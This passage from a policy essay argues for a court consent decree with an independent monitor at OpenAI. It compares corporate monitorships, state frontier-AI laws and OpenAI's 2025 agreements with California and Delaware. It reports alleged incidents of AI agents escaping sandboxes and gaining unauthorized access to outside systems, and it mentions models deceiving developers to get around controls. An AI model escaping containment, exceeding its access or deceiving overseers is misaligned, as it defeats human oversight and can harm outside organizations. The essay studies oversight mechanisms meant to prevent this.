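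Only some of this applies to an AI developer. A police department has no competitors and does much the same work from year to year, while OpenAI could lose customers by slowing down and will have replaced its models several times before a decree ends. The lesson from Seattle probably applies more widely: people change what they do when they know someone is examining it, and may drop useful work along with harmful work. OpenAI's staff might run fewer risky evaluations, which would reduce escapes but also leave the company knowing less about its models. Longer reports could mean that staff are being more careful or just protecting themselves.

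### Scholarship on corporate monitors

Legal scholars have mostly had to study corporate monitors through interviews and the text of agreements. Cristie Ford and David Hess interviewed monitors, officials and other experts for *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* (2009). They found that monitors tended to focus on policies and training and often did little about the culture that had led to the misconduct. That year, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether its agreements with companies worked.

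Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke, has written much of the later work. In *Modern-Day Monitorships* (2016), she argued that monitors now do such different jobs that no single set of rules suits them all. A monitor who enforces a judge's order needs different powers from one who advises a company on its compliance program. An average success rate for monitors would therefore be less useful than it sounds, even if someone could calculate one.

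Root Martinez's *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023) argues that the public should learn how monitorships turn out, because people who deal with a company after a scandal have an interest in knowing whether it has reformed. Published outcomes would also help judges choose monitors with good records and let researchers look for patterns across many companies. Outcomes could be published without disclosing everything a monitor sees.

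Secrecy may encourage companies to cooperate with monitors, as its defenders usually argue, but PG&E is a counterexample. Filip thanked the company's leaders and employees for their honest input even though his critical letters to Alsup had become public during the probation. PG&E had already been through a criminal trial, though, so it may have had less left to hide than a company that settled early.

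Publishing outcomes would also help only if they were the right outcomes. Filip wrote that PG&E had largely met the numerical targets in its wildfire plan, so a report limited to those targets would have made the plan look successful. Within weeks of Alsup's final comments, Dalton reported that the state had awarded PG&E a safety certificate because it met the legal requirements.

### Which features went with better results

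The case for independent inspection is the strongest. Filip's team found hazardous trees that PG&E's contractors had recorded as safe. PwC started from Facebook's description of its own controls and gave a favorable opinion after one of the largest misuses of data in the company's history. Two cases can't prove much, but the randomized experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat supports the same conclusion, and the factories there also polluted less.

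Measures also worked better when they were closely tied to the harm. The total mileage of PG&E's work was a poor guide to fire risk, but the share done in the most dangerous places showed the problem clearly. The tests of Meta's housing advertisements with its system on and off are better evidence of cause than anything from PG&E.

A court's power to enforce an order seems to help, but the evidence is weaker. Goh's results and the experience of Miami and Cleveland suggest that advice alone isn't enough. Alsup had more power than most judges and still considered the probation a failure. He chose not to order power shutoffs when PG&E resisted them, so the failure may reflect a judge's reluctance to overrule engineers as much as the limits of a court's authority.

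The scope of an order also matters, though the only evidence is from individual cases. PG&E's monitor was examining gas pipelines when the company's power lines started the deadliest fires, and Microsoft's decree didn't cover the phones that changed its market. Turnover in leadership probably also made monitoring less effective. PG&E had five chief executives and at least 45 board members during the monitorship, and Filip, the monitor, thought long-serving employees had grown cynical about each new set of priorities.

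A decree for OpenAI could produce better evidence than any of these cases if the parties planned for it. Catastrophes are too rare to count, but smaller failures may be common enough, since California alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing. The monitor could measure these failures for a few months, then begin unannounced inspections of a randomly chosen half of OpenAI's evaluation teams. After six months, it could compare the two halves before inspecting everyone. It would have to search both halves' logs equally thoroughly, or the inspected teams would look worse because someone was checking them.

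## Decrees as a substitute for legislation

If a statute already required a monitor at OpenAI, a state wouldn't have to bargain for one. Three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, but Congress hasn't. A decree would have to add something to the state laws and survive any law Congress later passes.

### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The three laws share a template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and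 tell the state about critical safety incidents. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a large developer could hardly avoid the laws by leaving those states.

| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting an incident | Independent audit | What a decree could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None | Outside inspection and faster reporting |
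| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None | Outside inspection and protection for employees who report problems |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly | Inspection before 2028 and between audits |

The reporting duty covers only certain incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, defines a critical safety incident much as California's law does. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

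No injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under the rule on deception, but it could have disputed almost every part of that rule. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's claim that OpenAI has publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control. A decree could require OpenAI to report every escape to the monitor within two days, even if nobody was hurt.

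The Illinois audit is the closest thing in these laws to a monitor. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The senate's text entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer then redacts the report, publishes it and sends the redacted copy to the state.

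A decree could give the judge the full report and check the company against a standard the company didn't write. It could also start sooner, since Illinois won't require an audit until about 18 months after the governor signed the law. At its recent pace, OpenAI would make about 20 releases in that time. The law's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, far less than OpenAI might gain from an early launch.

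Congress had dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) says that another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. Democrats will control both chambers from January.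 *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) suggests that this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state rules.

The Trump administration has strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't override a state law by itself. The administration has also influenced model releases directly, for example through its informal request over GPT-5.6. A decree would put conditions on a release in writing and let either side take a dispute to a judge.

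### What California and Delaware negotiated in 2025

OpenAI has already accepted some safety duties in a negotiation with states that arose from charity law. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California, so it needed both states' attorneys general not to object when it restructured its for-profit business. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and finished it just over a year later. California reached its own agreement with OpenAI at the same time.

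The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release." This power is stronger than a duty to follow a framework, because the committee can act on a danger the framework missed. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also required a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair can't be a director of the for-profit company but can attend all its board meetings.

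The agreement gave California's attorney general much less access than it gave the committee. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year, to provide timely information about OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a weakening of its own rights over the company, or a headquarters move out of California. The state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review those transactions. Nothing in the agreement lets the state read agent logs, test a model or interview an engineer, so it would have to use its ordinary powers of investigation to do so.

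The agreement differs from a decree mainly in who checks compliance and how the state enforces it. OpenAI's own directors have the power to stop a model, and no outsider reports on whether they use it. OpenAI accepted the San Francisco Superior Court's authority over disputes, but no judge entered the agreement as an order, so California couldn't go straight to contempt proceedings if OpenAI broke it. The agreement is tougher than most decrees in one respect, because it has no end date and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent.

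### The first year

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has given the best evidence that these powers are real. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and that nobody had pushed back. This partly answers an early criticism by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But the public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

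The public also doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the escapes before the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain points out that the committee's members are part-time directors, and found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization." OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval.

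Critics disagree about some of the formal duties. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board on September 9, which met the requirement for a second director who sits only on that board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the board's 11 members still sit on both boards. It also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, while Not For Private Gain rates the duty to keep the mission unchanged as met. The two judgments may rest on different texts. The agreement protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so OpenAI could describe its mission differently elsewhere without breaching the agreement.

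Jennings said in 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom," as Not For Private Gain recalled soon after the deal. When California sued over the Hugging Face attack, it brought consumer protection and nuisance claims instead of suing to enforce the agreement. The California Attorney General hasn't publicly explained this choice, but the agreement would have been an awkward basis for the case because it has no rule on when to stop an evaluation, and its ban on directors weighing profit in safety decisions is hard to check from outside.

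### The case for a decree

Writers on AI safety have mostly argued for legislation, voluntary commitments or liability, and few, if any, have made a detailed case for consent decrees. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, comes fairly close in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would use courts to make developers pay for dangerous conduct, with punitive damages for narrowly avoided catastrophes. But he relies on the prospect of damages, rather than years of inspections, to make companies careful. After Meta's settlement, Jennifer King of Stanford told Tech Policy Press that the deal put AI developers "on notice" to have protections for children ready now. She was predicting how companies would react, and she was talking about teenagers rather than escaped agents.

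Tobacco is the standard example in the larger literature on what scholars call regulation through litigation. In 1997 state attorneys general and the big cigarette companies agreed on a national deal that needed an act of Congress. The bill died in the Senate in June 1998. Five months later 46 states settled directly with the four largest companies, which agreed to pay more than $200 billion and accept limits on marketing, including a ban on billboards. Courts in each state entered consent decrees. The settlement had limited cigarette marketing for more than a decade by the time Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco in 2009.

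Still, lawsuits aren't always faster than legislation. Meta's case took almost three years to settle. Delaware's review of OpenAI took a third as long because OpenAI needed the state's consent to restructure. The states may soon have similar leverage, since OpenAI is reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner, and investors will want to know what eleven state lawsuits might cost. If OpenAI signed a decree in early 2027, a monitor could start work months before Illinois requires its first audit.

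A decree can also deal with one company's faults in detail. A legislature writing for every large developer can require "cybersecurity practices" but can't sensibly write a rule about a particular sandbox at OpenAI. The computing threshold in the state laws excludes any dangerous model that a developer learns to train with less computing power, and lawmakers would have to amend each law to fix that. A decree could instead cover OpenAI's models based on what they can do.

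Another argument for a decree is that other companies and legislators could learn from it. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that privacy lawyers study the Federal Trade Commission's settlements much as they would study court decisions, and advise clients accordingly. A decree for OpenAI might work the same way. If its monitor found that a developer could watch 99.5% of agents' actions at a reasonable cost, a legislature could require that of every developer. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI wrote to California's governor after the Hugging Face attack to ask for independent audits and shutdown controls under SB 53. A decree would let California test both measures at OpenAI.

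### Objections and replies

Regulation by settlement puts public policy in the hands of a few lawyers. In *Smoke-Filled Rooms* (2002), the economist Kip Viscusi argued that the tobacco payments were in effect a tax on smokers that no legislature had voted for, and that the deal protected the big companies from new competitors. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, cites the similar complaint that Meta's settlement is "regulatory capture via litigation," and the objection that some of its terms would violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them. A state can use the threat of enormous penalties to get a company to agree to terms that the state couldn't lawfully impose.

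OpenAI's 2025 agreements drew similar criticism. Musk's lawyer called them a "hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025)). The charge of haste seems unfair, since both states had investigated for more than a year, but the public could not vote on the terms or comment on the final text.

Publishing decrees for comment could answer part of this objection. When the US Justice Department settles an antitrust case, federal law requires it to publish the proposed decree and take comments for 60 days before a judge decides whether it is in the public interest. The Microsoft settlement drew more than 30,000 comments. The judge in the Meta case, by contrast, entered the settlement on the day the parties filed it. California could promise to publish any draft decree with OpenAI and answer comments from engineers, competitors and victims.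 This would take two or three months, and OpenAI could accept temporary limits on its agents in the meantime.

Comments don't make the negotiators accountable, however. Voters elect most attorneys general, but they rarely choose one because of an AI settlement, and an official who wants to announce a large payment might give up inspection rights to get it. Publishing the monitor's findings would help voters judge the deal later. It would also be sensible to settle the safety terms before negotiating the payment.

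A decree's narrow reach is harder to defend. SB 53 applies to every large developer, while a decree with OpenAI would leave its competitors under their own rules, even though Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The usual reply is that a remedy should apply to the company whose conduct led to the lawsuit. That argument justifies repairs to OpenAI's sandbox better than it justifies a release hold.

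States could also impose conflicting terms. A developer can meet all three states' deadlines for reporting incidents by following the shortest, but it can't obey both an order to keep all of its agents' logs and an order to delete users' data that the logs contain. Meta's settlement deals with some of this by extending any stricter terms that Meta accepts in one state to all the settling states within 30 days. An AI decree could copy that rule and have a single judge or referee resolve contradictory terms.

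Congress could make much of this irrelevant by preempting state law. The effect on a decree would depend on the statute's wording, especially whether it spared general consumer protection laws. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a federal law on airlines preempted passengers' claims under Illinois' consumer fraud statute but allowed their claims that the airline had broken its own contract. California could argue by analogy that a decree enforces promises OpenAI chose to make. OpenAI could answer that the state's lawyers wrote those promises and that it accepted them under threat of penalties, so enforcing them would amount to state regulation. If that argument failed, OpenAI could still ask the judge to modify the decree because the law had changed.

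The parties could plan for federal legislation by having the decree end a duty once federal law imposes an equivalent one with outside inspection. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, all three state laws similarly let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, though Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own. If Congress blocked state oversight without replacing it, the decree's protection would be uncertain, and no clause could fully remove that uncertainty.

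Legislation could also weaken the lawsuits that lead to decrees. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which an Illinois senator introduced in February 2026, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it published certain safety documents and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. By contrast, the senate's version of SB 315 preserves remedies under existing law, so Illinois could enforce the bill's audit requirement and still sue for something stronger.

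### Could one decree bind an industry?

Meta's settlement includes an attempt to deal with competitors that are not bound by it. About $12 billion of Meta's payments are guaranteed. If its main competitors come under similar obligations, Meta must pay roughly $5.3 billion more, extend its nighttime block for teenagers and tighten its daily time limit. Bansal and Hendrix list those competitors as TikTok, YouTube and Snap, while Calvert names only TikTok and YouTube's owner, Google. The competitors can meet the condition by settling, by becoming subject to a law with equivalent duties, or by complying voluntarily in a way that someone verifies. They would also have to pay, and Calvert puts the amount at about $5.3 billion each for Google and TikTok.

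This gives Meta mixed incentives. It pays less if its competitors refuse, but it then operates under limits they don't have. Within hours of the settlement, Meta published a letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same protections. It may value having competitors follow the same rules at more than $5.3 billion, or it may have expected them to refuse and wanted the publicity. Google and TikTok have to compare the price with the risk that the states will sue them too. In September, Calvert thought they might not join.

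The table applies Meta's terms to a release hold for OpenAI.

| Term in Meta's settlement | Equivalent for OpenAI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter limits begin when competitors accept similar ones | The hold begins when Anthropic and Google accept one | It may never begin |
| Competitors can comply voluntarily | Developers agree to hold their models until they pass the same tests | An agreement to delay products could violate antitrust law |
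| If a competitor gets better terms from a state, Meta gets them too | If Anthropic negotiates a shorter hold, OpenAI gets it too | One lenient deal weakens the others |
| A large new competitor can undo the condition | A new developer with an equally capable model suspends the hold | That developer may be abroad, where a state can't easily reach it |

The last term would cause the most trouble. In Meta's settlement, a new app counts only if it has at least five million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it, for four months in a row. Few apps reach that size. A new AI developer could catch up much faster, and even one with few customers could release a model's weights for anyone to download. If every such release suspended the hold, the hold would seldom apply to OpenAI.

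The 1998 tobacco settlement offers better evidence that a settlement can spread, because more than 25 years have passed. It cut a state's payments if the companies that signed lost market share to companies that hadn't, unless the state passed a law making the others put money in escrow for future claims. All 46 states passed such a law. Dozens of smaller companies eventually joined the settlement because these laws, and not the decrees alone, had made it expensive to stay out.

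For AI, this suggests phasing in the duties. OpenAI should have to contain and monitor its agents from the first day, since an escape would be just as harmful whatever its competitors did. A broad release hold could wait until other leading developers were under similar rules, preferably through a statute. The decree would then give OpenAI a reason to lobby for that statute, or at least weaken its reasons for opposing it.

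### Audits, contracts and licensed certifiers

A legislature that wanted outside oversight could rely on contracts like the one California made with OpenAI, or license private organizations to certify developers, instead of requiring an annual audit like Illinois'. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of licensing in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the outcomes they wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company would have to buy the services of one.

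| Arrangement | Developers covered | Who sets the safety standard | If a developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court decree | The company that signs | The parties, with a judge's approval | The judge can order a correction and use contempt |
| Statutory audit in Illinois | Every large frontier developer | Mostly the developer, in its own framework | The attorney general can sue for a fine |
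| Supervision by contract | Each developer that agrees | The parties | The other party can sue for breach |
| Licensed certifier | Every developer the law covers | The certifier, under goals set by the government | The developer can lose its certificate |

The main advantage of the statutory audit is that it applies to every developer the law covers, without anyone having to wait for an accident or prove a violation. Because competitors are audited too, accepting an auditor doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage. Illinois could also fix the audit's main weaknesses without copying a decree, by letting the state see the unredacted report, requiring several inspections a year, and having the state assign the auditor. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat suggests that the last change might matter most.

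Contracts are quicker to arrange, and they can be strong if the company needs something in return. California got a permanent commitment in 2025 because OpenAI wanted to restructure. Similarly, the February bill in Illinois would offer developers protection from liability, and one way to earn it would be to sign a suitable agreement with a federal agency. But a developer that needs nothing has little reason to sign, and a government that wants a good relationship with the company may not enforce the contract. Contracts seem best suited to filling gaps, such as giving evaluators access to a model months before a law requires it.

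Licensed certifiers could adapt faster than a legislature. Competition might lead them to develop better tests, but it could also lead them to attract customers by being lenient. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a certifier operating under European law, had approved PIP's quality system, and maintained afterward that PIP had deceived it. Hadfield and Clark would have the government check the certifiers and withdraw the licenses of bad ones. To do that well, the government would need some of the same scarce experts that using certifiers was meant to save it from hiring. There may also be too few qualified organizations for real competition, at least for the next several years.

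A decree makes the most sense as a way to deal with OpenAI's particular failures until a general system can take over. It could have no fixed end date and keep the monitor in place until a statutory inspector had equivalent access, had tested the same safeguards and had read the monitor's unredacted reports. California could begin drafting the terms of that handover now, because SB 53 still provides no auditor to replace the monitor.
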